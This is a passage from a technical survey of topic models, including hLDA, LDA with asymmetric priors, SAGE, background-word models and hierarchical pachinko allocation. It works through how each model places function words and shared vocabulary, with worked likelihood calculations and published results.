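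The exchange between root and children works only if the documents stay away from the child's end of the line. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the level weights can take any value, whether or not they follow a Dirichlet distribution. A Dirichlet distribution gives some probability to root shares arbitrarily close to zero, so in a large enough collection some documents come close to the child's end.

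How many documents have a root share near zero depends heavily on the prior. With three levels and the uniform Dirichlet distribution that Chakraborty and colleagues use in one of their simulations, about 10 per cent of documents have a root share below 0.05. Under the level prior of the hLDA journal runs, fewer than one abstract in a million would have a root share even below 0.25. English prose is much closer to the second case, since almost all abstracts contain function words. So although the theorem is correct, ordinary text lacks the identifying evidence it relies on for function words.

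Chakraborty and colleagues also show what goes wrong without their conditions. In one of their examples, four topics form the corners of a rectangle. In a version with words, each topic divides its probability equally between two words: "rat" and "memory", "rat" and "vision", "monkey" and "vision", and "monkey" and "memory". Suppose a three-level tree has a root with one child, and that child has two leaves. The first and third topics could be the root and its child, with the second and fourth as leaves, or the roles could be reversed. Each tree cuts the rectangle into two triangles along a different diagonal. If documents are spread evenly over the triangles, both trees produce the same corpus. Such a coincidence is unlikely with thousands of words and a few dozen topics.

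A more ordinary gap arises when a topic has only one child. In the same model, one topic is more general than another if more paths contain it. The same documents use a topic and its only child, so the data can't determine which is the parent. The paper proves that the paths determine the tree completely if every topic above the leaves has at least two children. In hLDA, the level prior treats the levels differently, so it would determine which topic is the parent.

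### How the priors choose among equal fits

Where the data leave a choice, the model's priors make it. For a complete set of assignments, the model has a score, the joint probability of all the words and all their assignments. Blei and colleagues use this score to select the state of the sampler that they print. Chakraborty and colleagues write it out for their model as a product with one factor for every topic and one for every document, apart from the path probabilities. For a topic that holds n words, n(w) of them occurrences of word w, the factor is

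Γ(Vη) / Γ(n + Vη) × Πw Γ(n(w) + η) / Γ(η)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, and V is again the vocabulary size. The formula is easier to read as a product over occurrences, in which a word that occurs four times in the topic contributes η × (1 + η) × (2 + η) × (3 + η). The first fraction, the normalising term, equals 1 divided by Vη × (Vη + 1) × … × (Vη + n − 1) and depends only on the topic's size.

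Every topic that holds a word thus contributes one factor of η for the word's first occurrence there. With η = 0.01, that factor lowers the score by 4.6 nats. (A nat is a unit of log probability, equal to a factor of about 2.7.) The score drops by this amount once if only the root holds "the", but ten times if ten branches each hold their own copy, a difference of 41 nats for a single word. A small η therefore favours one copy at the root.

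The other terms are much larger than this one, so the full score has to include them. Consider 20 documents of 100 words, ten on each branch. Every document contains "the" 40 times, "model" 10 times and its branch's own word, "neuron" or "kernel", 50 times. The vocabulary has 1,000 terms and η is 0.01. One state puts "the" and "model" at the root. Another puts "the" at the root and "model" in both children. A third puts both words in both children and leaves the root empty. All three can match the documents' frequencies exactly. Every document has the same root share, so the data lack the variation that could distinguish the three states.

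Moving "model" from the root to the children changes the score as follows. The extra factor of η costs 4.6 nats, and the remaining word factors cost 139.6. The normalising terms gain 97.0 nats. The last term concerns the level weights. For a document with n₀ words at the root and n₁ in the child, the prior contributes

Γ(2α) / Γ(α)² × Γ(n₀ + α) Γ(n₁ + α) / Γ(n₀ + n₁ + 2α)

where α is the parameter of the level prior. With α = 1, which makes all root shares equally likely, this term gains 39.9 nats over the 20 documents. The net result is a loss of 7.3 nats, so the state with "model" at the root is about 1,500 times as probable.

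The table gives the scores of the other two states relative to the state with both words at the root, for three level priors. A positive number means that the state with copies in the children scores higher.

| Level prior | "model" in both children | "the" and "model" in both children |
|---|---|---|
| α = 50, root shares close to one half | −27 | −831 |
| α = 1, all root shares equally likely | −7 | −22 |
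| α = 0.1, most documents use mainly one level | −7 | +81 |

With α = 0.1, the prior favors documents that take nearly all their words from a single level. Using one level in each of the 20 documents then raises the probability more than duplicating two words lowers it, so the best of the three states has an empty root. This preference for few active topics resembles the sparsity penalty in an SAE. With α = 50, the root prior in the hLDA journal runs, an empty root is far too improbable to be the best state.

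The level prior matters little in the first column of results because both states there use two levels in every document. It matters a great deal when a level could become empty. The number of documents also matters because each document adds a level term, whereas the penalty for duplicating a word grows mainly with the number of branches.

A larger η can make copies less favorable. With η = 1 and α = 1, the state with "model" in both children is worse by 55 nats instead of 7. Each topic then starts with 1,000 imaginary words, which dilute a small topic more than a large one, so it is better to put shared words in the largest topic. The penalty of a factor of η per copy is the main consideration only when Vη is small compared with the number of words in each topic.

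These figures compare single states. A sampler also spends time in states that divide a word's occurrences between levels, as in the second row of the first table, and there are far more of these.

### Simulated trees

In a simulation the true tree is known, so we can check whether the evidence and the priors together lead a sampler to it. Every corpus in the 2003 simulations by Blei and colleagues had 100 documents of 1,000 words and a vocabulary of 100 terms, and the sampler used the same topic-word prior as the simulation. The table shows how often the sampler found the exact tree, or came within one leaf of it, for each of the five trees.

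| Leaves in the tree | Topics at the second level | Leaves below each | Exact tree | Exact tree or one leaf wrong | All other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 5 to 7 | 70% | 84% | 16% |
| 22 | 4 | 5 or 6 | 48% | 78% | 22% |
| 22 | 4 | 4 or 6 | 52% | 88% | 12% |
| 25 | 5 | 4 to 6 | 50% | 72% | 28% |
| 27 | 5 | 4 to 7 | 30% | 70% | 30% |

No inferred tree differed from the true one by more than three topics. With 100 in total, each leaf has only four to six documents on average, so errors at the leaves are unsurprising. The tree with the most leaves did worst.

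Another test in the same paper bears more directly on how a sampler divides shared words. The vocabulary is a five-by-five grid of terms, and each topic is a row or column of the grid. The root is the bottom row, and its two children are the leftmost and rightmost columns, so each child shares one corner word with the root. The sampler recovered the correct hierarchy from 100 documents, but the paper gives no numbers for how it divided the occurrences of the corner words.

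The ten later data sets again had 100 documents and 100 terms, but the documents were shorter, at 250 words each. In one of these data sets, the inferred tree had a higher posterior probability than the true tree, which Blei and colleagues attribute to the limited amount of data. Restarting the sampler or running it longer would not fix such an error, because the wrong tree is more probable under the model.

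Chakraborty and colleagues gave their sampler the correct tree shape and tested whether it could find the topics and place them correctly in the tree. One experiment used two paths that share only the root, with 10 terms and documents of 50 or 100 words. Another used four paths, with 30 terms and documents of 150 or 300 words. They ran eight samplers in parallel on each simulated corpus and kept the one with the highest likelihood, which had the correct sharing structure in all 390 corpora. The distance between the estimated and true topics shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of documents, faster than the paper's theory guarantees.

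Individual samplers were less reliable. In one run on the four-path tree, every true topic had an estimated topic close to it, but the one matching the true root was at a leaf and was still there after 10,000 iterations. This run would have scored well on a measure that only compared topics with their true counterparts, so the paper checks each topic's position separately.

In a third experiment they treated the tree's shape as unknown and fitted eight candidate trees to 280 of 400 short documents. Among the five candidates with the true number of topics, the true tree predicted the other 120 documents best. Three larger trees that contained the true one did almost as well. The only sign that these trees were too large was that the fitted models assigned very few documents to their extra paths.

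## Common words without a tree: uneven priors and background distributions

The level prior in hLDA, as well as the tree, could explain why function words collect at the root. This prior gives the root about half of every document, whereas the usual LDA prior treats all topics alike. A flat model whose prior favours some topics over others can show whether the tree is needed.

### Four combinations of priors

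LDA has two Dirichlet priors, one for the topic proportions of each document and one for the word probabilities of each topic. An even (symmetric) prior gives every topic, or every word, the same expected probability, while an uneven (asymmetric) prior gives some a higher expected probability than others. *Rethinking LDA* (Wallach, Mimno and McCallum, 2009) tested all four combinations.

In their notation, the estimated share of topic t in document d is

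(n(t, d) + α · m(t)) / (n(d) + α)

where n(t, d) is the number of the document's words in topic t and n(d) is the document's length. The prior shares m(t) add up to one over all topics, and α is the strength of the prior. The product α · m(t) therefore acts as a number of imaginary words of topic t in every document. Under an even prior it is the same for all topics.

In Wallach and colleagues' uneven models, the sampler estimates the prior shares from the documents, so the favoured topics aren't picked by hand. The more documents use a topic, the larger its prior share becomes, and the more likely the next document is to use it.

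They applied the four models to three collections. One was a set of patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, and they left its stop words in to make the test harder.

| Collection | Documents | Words | Vocabulary | Stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent abstracts | 1,016 | 103,499 | 6,068 | kept |
| 20 Newsgroups postings | 540 | 80,012 | 14,492 | removed |
| New York Times articles | 1,768 | 477,465 | 41,961 | removed |

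Each model had 25, 50, 75 or 100 topics, with five runs per setting from different random starts and 5,000 sampling iterations per run. For the patent abstracts with 50 topics, the paper ranks the topics by how much the model uses them and prints the top words of five. The table gives these words with each topic's weight, α · m(t). The order of the panels in the paper's figure suggests that the weight of 0.895 belongs to the model where only the topic prior is uneven, and the weight of 1.300 to the model where both priors are uneven.

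| Rank | Both priors even | Uneven topic prior, even word prior | Both priors uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, field, emission, an, electron, the (0.080) | the, a, of, to, and, is, in (0.895) | the, a, of, to, and, is, in (1.300) |
| 5 | a, the, carbon, and, gas, to, an (0.080) | carbon, nanotubes, nanotube, catalyst (0.187) | and, are, of, for, in, as, such (0.257) |
| 10 | the, of, a, to, and, about, at (0.080) | sub, is, c, or, and, n, sup (0.043) | a, carbon, material, as, structure, nanotube (0.135) |
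| 20 | of, a, surface, the, with, in, contact (0.080) | fullerene, compound, fullerenes (0.061) | diameter, swnt, about, nm, than, fiber, swnts (0.065) |
| 30 | the, a, and, to, is, of, liquid (0.080) | material, particles, coating, inorganic (0.044) | compositions, polymers, polymer, contain (0.029) |

When both priors are even, all five topics contain "the". When only the word prior is uneven, every topic has a weight of 0.042 and "the" is still in all five lists. When the topic prior is uneven, the most used topic consists of function words, and the topics on fullerenes and polymers have none among their top words. The separation is imperfect here too, since one model has a second function-word topic at rank 5 and the other has "is", "or" and "and" in a topic that otherwise looks like the remains of chemical formulas.

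The paper measures fit by the joint probability of the words and their topic assignments, the same kind of score used to choose between the states of the two-branch tree. On the patent abstracts with 50 topics, the model in which only the topic prior was uneven scored −6.62 nats per word and the fully even model −6.91, a difference of about 30,000 nats over the whole collection. On the two collections without stop words, the difference was only 0.03 nats per word, so most of the advantage seems to come from the stop words.

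The advantage on new text was much smaller. On held-out patent abstracts, the model with an uneven topic prior scored 0.03 to 0.05 nats per word better, depending on the number of topics, which makes the probability of a typical word 3 to 5 per cent higher. Two sets of topics that look very different to a reader can predict new text almost equally well, as the exchange between root and children would also suggest.

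The uneven topic prior also made the results more stable. Wallach and colleagues measured how much the topic assignments differed between runs of the same model, on a scale where zero means identical. On the patent abstracts, the average distance was 4.18 with the uneven topic prior and 5.93 with even priors. The difference was smaller on the newsgroup postings, at 3.36 and 3.49. When they raised the number of topics from 25 to 100, the uneven prior kept 80 per cent of the words of the largest topic within seven topics, while the even prior spread them over many more.

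### Why the uneven prior gathers common words

The weights in the table are small. A topic with a weight of 0.895 starts each document with less than one imaginary word, whereas hLDA's level prior in the journal runs was worth 100. Using an additional topic in a document lowers the score, and a larger weight for that topic reduces the penalty.

Suppose an abstract has 50 function words and 50 subject words. In one state of the sampler, all 100 words belong to a subject topic that has its own copies of the function words. In another, the function words belong to a common topic and the subject words belong to a subject topic without those copies. Each topic in the second state gives all its probability to one kind of word instead of splitting it between two, so every word is twice as probable under its topic. This raises the log likelihood of the words given their topics by 100 × ln 2 = 69.3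 nats.

Dividing the document between two topics lowers its log probability by an amount that follows from the same gamma-function formula as the level weights in the two-branch tree. With a weight of 0.080 for each topic, the reduction is 72.2 nats, and the state with copies is better by 2.9 nats. With a weight of 0.895 for the common topic and 0.05 for the subject topic, the reduction is 66.6 nats, and the state with a common topic is better by 2.7 nats. The uneven prior thus changes the odds in every such document from about 18 to 1 for the copies to about 15 to 1 against them.

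This calculation covers only the document's part of the score. The topic-word prior penalizes copies under both topic priors, so the even prior doesn't make copies inevitable. The runs with even priors still produced them, perhaps partly because no topic starts with an advantage that would attract function words, so the sampler can settle into a state with copies and stay there.

An uneven word prior has the opposite effect from an uneven topic prior. It pulls every topic towards the word frequencies of the whole corpus, so every topic starts with a high probability for "the". Wallach and colleagues argue that a topic should be free to differ from all others, and that unequal word frequencies are better explained by some topics being more common in all documents. Their results support this, because in the model where both priors could be uneven, the sampler made the word prior practically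 even.

Wallach and colleagues mention pachinko allocation, which arranges topics in layers, and a language model by Wallach that takes word order into account. Both handled very common words well, but both also had uneven priors fitted to the data, so these earlier studies could not separate the effect of a model's structure from the effect of its priors. The flat model has no layers and ignores word order, so its result shows that the prior alone can gather common words in a few topics.

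A flat model with an uneven prior can also gather function words into one topic. This weakens the interpretation that function words reach the root of an hLDA tree because the model represents levels of abstraction. Unlike the flat model, the tree groups the remaining topics by subject and marks the root as the shared topic. In the flat model, only its size and word list distinguish the function-word topic from the other 49.

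### A switch for background words

Another way to keep common words out of the topics is to give them their own distribution. In *Modeling General and Specific Aspects of Documents with a Probabilistic Topic Model*, Chemudugunta, Smyth and Steyvers (2006) add to LDA a background distribution for the whole corpus and a distribution of "special" words for each document. They wanted to improve document search. A search for "election", "campaign" and "Camejo", the name of a minor vice-presidential candidate, should return articles about elections that also mention Camejo, but an LDA model tends to match only the general subject.

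For each word, a switch selects one of three routes:

p(w | d) = λ(d, 0) · Σₜ θ(d, t) · β(t, w) + λ(d, 1) · ψ(d, w) + λ(d, 2) · Ω(w)

The three values of λ are each route's share of document d, and they add up to one. The first route is ordinary LDA with topics t, the second uses the document's special words ψ, and the third uses the background Ω. The sampler infers each word's switch and topic together.

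The prior favors the background over any single topic. The prior on the switch is even, so before the sampler has assigned any words, each of the three routes has probability 1/3 in a document. The 200 topics share the first route equally, so each starts at 1/600. The background therefore starts with 200 times the weight of a topic, although the model's topic prior is even. The prior as a whole is weak, equivalent to 0.9 imaginary words per document, so the data can easily outweigh it.

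Special words have a very small topic-word prior of 0.0001, so a word is unlikely to enter a document's special list. Once it does, its other occurrences in that document are likely to be assigned there too. In a run on 3,104 *New York Times* articles that mention Enron, the special words included the misspelling "biznesmen" and, in an article about a railway executive, "Snow" and "CSX". These words occur several times in one article and rarely elsewhere.

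The model with a background was fitted to four collections. The table gives the share of words on the special and background routes, and some of the most probable background words. Many of these words are stems, such as "polici" for "policy".

| Collection | Documents | Mean length | Special words | Background | Background words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS papers | 1,740 | 1,323 | 25% | 10% | set, number, results, case, problem |
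| US patents | 6,711 | 2,237 | 58% | 5% | fig, end, extend, invent, view |
| Associated Press articles | 10,000 | 243 | 11% | 6% | nation, sai, presid, polici, issu |
| Federal Register documents | 2,500 | 2,533 | 50% | 11% | tagnum, itag, requir, includ, section |

The background words reflect each collection. "Fig" is common in patents because they refer to figures, and "tagnum" is probably left over from the formatting of the government's files. The lists contain other common words but no function words, presumably because these had already been removed, as they were from the Enron articles.

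Once the model was given 10 to 20 per cent of a test document, it predicted the remaining words clearly better than LDA. It also scored higher than LDA in all 12 comparisons on searches of the news articles and the Federal Register, and the gain was statistically significant in six. But a version with special words and no background had a significant gain over LDA in ten of the 12, and the two versions did not differ significantly. The gain therefore came from the special words, and the evidence for the background is that its word lists make sense.

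The sampler learns the background distribution along with the topics. Topics can also assign probability to "set" or "number", and the priors determine whether the topics or the background account for these words, as they did in the two-branch tree.

### SAGE: deviations from a fixed background

Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing (2011), in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text*, fix the background in advance. They object that an LDA model has to learn the high frequency of "the" and "of" again for every topic, which wastes training data. They also want to avoid the switch, since it adds another unknown for every word. In their model, SAGE, a topic is a list of differences from the background:

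β(k, w) = exp(m(w) + η(k, w)) / Σᵥ exp(m(v) + η(k, v))

Here m(w) is the log of the word's background frequency, and η(k, w) is topic k's deviation for that word. (This η is unrelated to the topic-word prior η in hLDA.) The denominator makes the topic's probabilities sum to one. A sparsity-inducing prior pushes most deviations to exactly zero, and a word with zero deviation keeps its background weight.

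The invented corpus about dogs and fish shows how this works. Its overall word frequencies are 0.4 for "the", 0.2 for "animal" and 0.1 each for "paw", "bark", "fin" and "gill". In the dog documents "bark" has a frequency of 0.2, so the dog topic needs a deviation of ln 2 = 0.69 for it:

exp(ln 0.1 + 0.69) = 0.2

"Paw" needs the same deviation. "Fin" and "gill" don't occur in the dog documents, and a deviation of −4.6 reduces each to 0.001, a hundredth of its background weight. "The" and "animal" have no deviation and keep their weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The weights add up to 1.002, so dividing by the total changes them very little, and "bark" ends up at 0.1996. The fish topic raises "fin" and "gill" and lowers "bark" and "paw" by the same amounts. Four of the six deviations are nonzero in each topic, but a real vocabulary has thousands of words that a given topic uses at the ordinary rate,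 and their deviations are zero.

If the background m could vary, the model could also halve the background weight of "animal" and give both topics a deviation of ln 2 for it, without changing the probability of any word in either topic. This is like the exchange between root and children, except that logarithms are added instead of probabilities. Opposite changes to all the deviations can cancel any changes to m. Fixing m at the corpus frequencies rules this out, so "animal" can have only one deviation in each topic. (Adding the same number to all of a topic's deviations would still leave its word probabilities unchanged, but the prior favours the version with the most zeros.) The part that the topics share belongs to the background by definition.

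The corpus average isn't always the best choice of background. Suppose two of three equally common topics use a word with a frequency of 0.3 and the third doesn't use it. The average is 0.2, so all three topics need a deviation, two upwards and one downwards. With a background of 0.3, only the third topic would need one. *Sparse Additive Text Models with Low Rank Background*, which extends SAGE, describes a single background for all topics as too strong an assumption. It uses a background that can differ between topics but combines only a few shared patterns.

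SAGE also changes what the model infers about each occurrence of a word. In hLDA, an occurrence of "the" belongs either to the root or to a lower topic. In SAGE, it always belongs to a topic whose distribution already includes the background. In a document that is half about dogs and half about fish, "the" is equally likely to come from either topic. SAGE separates general from specific vocabulary in its parameters, rather than by assigning each occurrence to one or the other.

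Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on several tasks, with these results:

- **Text classification.** They sorted 20 Newsgroups postings into 20 groups, with 11,269 training documents, 50,000 terms and no stop-word removal. SAGE beat the same classifier with a Dirichlet prior at every training-set size, by more than ten percentage points when training data were scarce. Between 90 and 98 per cent of the deviations were zero.
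- **Topic modelling.** On NIPS papers with 10,000 terms and stop words kept, SAGE predicted held-out text better than LDA in all five paired runs at both 25 and 50 topics. The share of nonzero deviations fell from 5 per cent with 10 topics to 1 per cent with 50, so the total number stayed at about 5,000.
- **Political blogs.** The task was to predict whether unseen blogs were left-wing or right-wing. The best median accuracy was 69.6 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent for the best earlier model.
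- **Locating Twitter users from their text.** The mean error was 845 kilometres, compared with 900 and 967 for two earlier systems, but both of those had a slightly lower median error (494 and 479 kilometres, against 501 for SAGE).

These gains come at least partly from better treatment of rare words, not only of function words. LDA's topics differed most in the rarest words, for which the counts are unreliable, while SAGE's topics hardly differed there. SAGE's advantage in classification was also smaller in a pilot experiment with a vocabulary of 10,000 terms.

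The blog model adds four components for each word: the background, a topic, a political side, and an interaction between that topic and that side. Only the background is fixed, so the model can still exchange deviations between the other three. If right-wing blogs used a word more often in all 30 topics, the model could describe this with one deviation for the right-wing side or with 30 interaction deviations. The sparsity prior favours the single deviation. In the fitted model, 82 per cent of the deviations for political side were zero, compared with 99.3 per cent for the interactions.

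### Deciding topic by topic which words are shared

Soleimani and Miller (2014), in *Parsimonious Topic Models with Salient Word Discovery*, also fix a shared distribution at the corpus frequencies. For every combination of a topic and a word, an on-off variable determines whether the topic uses its own probability for the word or the shared one. A topic-specific probability has to improve the fit by more than it costs. The cost is

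½ · ln(L / 2π)

plus a smaller term for the choice of which words are specific, where L is the total length of the documents that contain the topic.

With L = 100,000, the first part is 4.8 nats. If about 7 per cent of the vocabulary is already specific, the second part adds roughly 2.6, for a total of 7.4. The gain from a specific probability is approximately x · ln(x / e) − (x − e), where x is the number of times the word occurs in the topic and e is the number that the shared distribution predicts. A word predicted to occur once needs about 7 occurrences to become specific, one predicted 100 times needs about 141, and one predicted 1,000 times needs about 1,125. Frequent words need a smaller relative difference because their larger counts provide more evidence.

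The model was applied to three text collections after standard stop words were removed. The number of topics was determined automatically. The last column of the table gives the average number of topics in which a specific word is specific. The Reuters value is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Collection | Vocabulary | Topics | Specific words per topic | Words specific to any topic | Topics per specific word |
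|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohsumed (medical abstracts) | 12,072 | 105 | 863 | 11,182 | 8.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 54,520 | 36 | 1,640 | 22,070 | 2.7 |
| Reuters news | 16,000 | 40 | 506 | 7,150 | 2.8 |

Each topic has its own probabilities for only 3 to 7 per cent of the vocabulary. In the medical abstracts, nearly every word is specific to some topic, but an average word is specific to only 8 of the 105 topics.

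A word can be shared in one topic and specific in another. The stem "articl" is shared in a medical topic and specific in one about printers. In Reuters news, "compani" is shared in the topic on gold mining and specific in the topic on dividends. In a tree, such a word would have to be at the root, in several lower topics, or in both.

Soleimani and Miller also compared their parsimonious model with LDA plus one extra topic, with its word probabilities fixed at the corpus frequencies. The extra topic didn't greatly reduce the number of topics LDA used per document. The average fell from 6.4 to 5.3 in newsgroup postings and from 5.0 to 4.2 in Reuters articles, but rose from 10.6 to 12.5 in medical abstracts. The parsimonious model used between one and two topics per document in all three collections, partly because it also penalizes additional topics. It predicted held-out words better than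 LDA on the medical abstracts at every number of topics, and on the newsgroup postings at fewer than 60 topics.

The comparison suggests that a fixed background topic is not enough by itself, because ordinary LDA topics can still contain the common words. SAGE and the parsimonious model penalize each topic for every departure from the background, so the shared words tend to stay there.

### Deleting stop words first

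According to Wallach's slides *topic models*, deleting the usual stop words often replaces topics made up of "the", "and" and "of" with topics made up of "data", "model" and "results", and the user then has to write another stop-word list for that corpus.

The background lists from Chemudugunta and colleagues are similar, with "set", "number" and "results" at the top for the NIPS papers. In the parsimonious model, "write", "time" and "good" are among the most probable shared words of the newsgroup topics. Removing the most general words therefore doesn't solve the problem, because every corpus has some words that most of its documents use, and the next most general words take the place of those removed.

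Fan, Doshi-Velez and Miratrix (2017) measured this in *Assessing Topic Model Relevance* on three collections: 656,972 posts from online forums about autism, 49,558 reports of workplace accidents and 403 NIPS abstracts. "Child", "son" and "parent" are so common in the forum posts that they help little in identifying a post's topic. The same is true of "employee" and "hospitalized" in the accident reports. No standard stop-word list contains these words.

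In a separate study of the forum posts, they asked ten people to mark the uninformative words in the topics of three models. The evaluators marked 71 per cent of the words for the model that kept all stop words, 26 per cent for the one that deleted a standard list of 127, and 17 per cent for the one that deleted nothing and used special priors.

The third model reserves one of its 20 topics for common words and gives it an even word prior. The other 19 have an uneven word prior that favours words concentrated in a few documents over words spread throughout the corpus. This is consistent with the finding of Wallach and colleagues that an uneven word prior is harmful, because their prior pulled every topic towards the corpus frequencies, while this one pushes the 19 subject topics away from them.

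Fan and colleagues also tested the common advice to fit the priors to the data. They fitted models with different prior strengths and kept the one with the highest likelihood, but 29 to 38 per cent of the top words were still stop words, depending on the collection. This is weak evidence against an uneven topic prior, because they don't say whether the topic prior could be uneven. The percentages are also averages over all topics, so they can't show whether the stop words were concentrated in a few.

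As a compromise, Wallach and colleagues recommend deleting only a short standard list of determiners, prepositions and conjunctions, which works for any collection in a given language, and leaving the remaining common words to the uneven prior. A list written for a machine-learning corpus would delete "model" and "data", which carry meaning in those papers. Deletion also relies on the strong assumption that no subject topic uses any of the listed words at an unusual rate.

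### Coherence scores that favour stop words

Researchers often choose between topic models with an automatic measure of topic quality. The best known is coherence, which rewards topics whose top words occur in the same documents. For each pair of top words, it adds

ln((D(v, w) + 1) / D(v))

where D(v) is the number of documents that contain the higher-ranked word v, and D(v, w) is the number that contain both. The values are usually negative, and values closer to zero count as better.

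Fan and colleagues point out that stop words do well on this measure because they occur together so often. In the autism forums, "the" occurs in 74 per cent of posts, and "the" and "and" occur together in 58 per cent. Over 1,000 posts, this pair would score ln(581 / 740) = −0.24. "School" and "read" occur together in only 1.5 per cent of posts. If "school" occurred in 10 per cent of posts, the pair would score ln(16 / 100) = −1.83, although it is a much better guide to a post's subject.

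The forum results show the effect clearly. The table compares three of the models on the coherence of each topic's ten most probable words and the percentage of stop words among its top 30.

| Model | Coherence | Stop words | Average log lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, nothing deleted | −45.5 | 76% | 1.94 |
| LDA, priors fitted to the data | −105.8 | 38% | 4.73 |
| One common topic, 19 with uneven word priors | −143.3 | 10% | 6.71 |

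Of the three models, those with higher percentages of stop words had better coherence. On the accident reports, the model with nothing deleted also had the best coherence. The results on the NIPS abstracts are less clear. The abstracts contain few function words, and when coherence was calculated for 30 words per topic instead of ten, some models with fewer stop words scored better. Fan and colleagues don't object to using coherence with carefully cleaned vocabularies.

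They make the same criticism of pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. The argument is weaker here because two words that occur in every document occur together no more often than chance predicts, so they score exactly zero. But the average scores in their tests were all between −1.4 and −3.6, so a score of zero would still have looked better than a typical subject topic's.

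Their alternative is the log lift in the last column of the table, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a word's probability in a topic to its probability in the corpus. They average it over the topic's 30 most probable words. A shared word like "the" has a log lift close to zero, so a topic full of such words scores badly. For a SAGE model with corpus frequencies as its background, the log lift of a word is its deviation η(k, w) minus a constant for the topic. The measure assumes that common words are uninformative, so it was bound to favour models whose priors penalize them. It has some independent support, because in two of the three collections, though not in the accident reports, higher lift also went with more words that experts had marked as relevant.

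## Letting each word choose its path: hierarchical pachinko allocation and the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process

Background distributions separate the words that a whole corpus shares from the words of a single subject. Several subjects may also share many words that the rest of the corpus doesn't use. A tree can put these words in intermediate topics. Mimno, Li and McCallum (2007), in *Mixtures of Hierarchical Topics with Pachinko Allocation*, give the example of "games", "players" and "points", which appear in articles about professional sports and in articles about computer games. In hLDA, where each document follows one path, the two subjects can share a topic with these words only if both descend from it.

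That leaves a tree with three options, each with a drawback. It can put sports and computer games under a common parent, which separates computer games from the rest of computing. It can keep a copy of the shared words on each branch. Or it can move them to the root. Suppose that articles on sports and on computer games use "players" four times per 100 words, that articles on cookery never use it, and that every article draws half its words from the root. For the root alone to account for "players", it would have to give the word a probability of 0.08, and the expected count in 100 words of a cookery article would then also be four.

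The paper's other example is artificial intelligence. Natural language processing and computer vision both rely on machine learning, but all three fields also occur separately. A tree has to either place the other two fields below a single machine-learning topic or spread the vocabulary of machine learning over three topics.

### Topics with several parents

Mimno and colleagues replace the tree with a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows without loops in which a topic can have several parents. They start from an existing model called pachinko allocation. *Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation* (2012) describes its common form, in which a root is linked to a layer of super-topics and every super-topic is linked to every sub-topic in the layer below. For each word, the model draws a super-topic, then a sub-topic, and then the word itself from the sub-topic. A super-topic here has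 no words of its own, only proportions over sub-topics. Trained models often contain one sub-topic with a high proportion in every super-topic, which Mimno and colleagues describe as a "background" topic.

Hierarchical pachinko allocation (hPAM) gives the root and the super-topics their own word distributions. Koltcov and colleagues note that the user sets the number of topics at each level, whereas hLDA infers it. Each document has proportions θ₀ over the super-topics and, for every super-topic T, proportions θ(T, ·) over the sub-topics. Mimno and colleagues tested two versions, which differ in how they choose the level each word comes from.

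In the version with level shares, the procedure draws a super-topic T and a sub-topic t, and then one of the three levels on that path. The shares of the levels, ζ, belong to the path and are the same for all documents:

p(w | d) = Σ_T Σ_t θ₀(T) · θ(T, t) · [ζ₁(T, t) · φ₀(w) + ζ₂(T, t) · φ_T(w) + ζ₃(T, t) · φ_t(w)]

Here φ₀, φ_T and φ_t are the word distributions of the root, the super-topic and the sub-topic.

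The exit version has no level shares. Instead, each list of proportions has one extra entry, an exit. With 10 super-topics and 20 sub-topics, the root's list has 11 entries and each super-topic's list has 21. If the procedure draws the exit at the root, the word comes from the root topic. If it draws the exit at a super-topic, the word comes from that super-topic. Otherwise it continues to a sub-topic:

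p(w | d) = θ₀(exit) · φ₀(w) + Σ_T θ₀(T) · [θ(T, exit) · φ_T(w) + Σ_t θ(T, t) · φ_t(w)]

The exit version can handle "players" with one sub-topic that gives "games" a probability of 0.5, "points" 0.3 and "players" 0.2. In a sports article, half the words exit at the root and the other half go on to the sports super-topic. From there, a word goes to the sub-topic with probability 0.4. The probability of "players" is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or four occurrences per 100 words. An article on computer games can reach the same sub-topic through a computing super-topic. In a cookery article, the super-topic gives the sub-topic no weight, so the model doesn't predict the word there.

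The extra links don't determine how to divide words between levels. Suppose a path in the version with level shares takes 0.5 of its words from the root, 0.3 from the super-topic and 0.2 from the sub-topic. If every sub-topic absorbs some of the root topic, so that a fifth of its probability now comes from the root topic, level shares of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25 leave every word's probability on this path unchanged. Other paths need a similar adjustment. The two-branch tree allowed the same exchange between root and child, but a document with few root words could limit it. Here the limit is the smallest root share of any path, and no document can have a root share below that.

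In the level version, the Gibbs sampler multiplies four factors: the document's share of the super-topic, its share of the sub-topic within that super-topic, the path's share of the level, and the word's smoothed frequency in the topic at that level. The prior on the levels is weaker than in hLDA. It adds 10 imaginary words to each level of each path for the whole collection, whereas the same value of 10 in Mimno and colleagues' hLDA runs presumably applies to each document separately. It also weights the levels equally, while the level prior in the hLDA journal runs favours the root.

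### Where the shared words went

The main test used 5,000 abstracts from the biomedical database Medline, drawn from 11 journals in clearly different fields, including neurology, haematology and virology. The printed topics come from the exit version with 10 super-topics and 20 sub-topics.

Common, uninformative words went to the root. None of the printed lists contains a function word, so Mimno and colleagues presumably deleted these beforehand. Other general words formed sub-topics that most super-topics use heavily. The top words of one are "results", "study", "specific", "studies" and "role", and those of another include "levels", "increased", "significantly" and "compared". Several super-topics share sub-topics that distinguish types of study, such as research on patients and research on rats. The leukaemia sub-topic belongs almost entirely to one super-topic.

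"Levels" and "increased" may have been left out of the root because words at the root keep fixed ratios to one another in every document. A methods abstract may contain few measurements but use as many general words as any other abstract. A separate sub-topic allows the share of measurement words to vary between documents. In the two-branch tree, this kind of variation kept "we" in the child topics, with a copy in each. hPAM can represent the same variation with a single copy.

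Words still repeat along a path. "Virus" is a top word of the virology super-topic and of two of its heavily weighted sub-topics. "Specific" is a top word of the super-topic on blood cells and of the sub-topic on study results below it.

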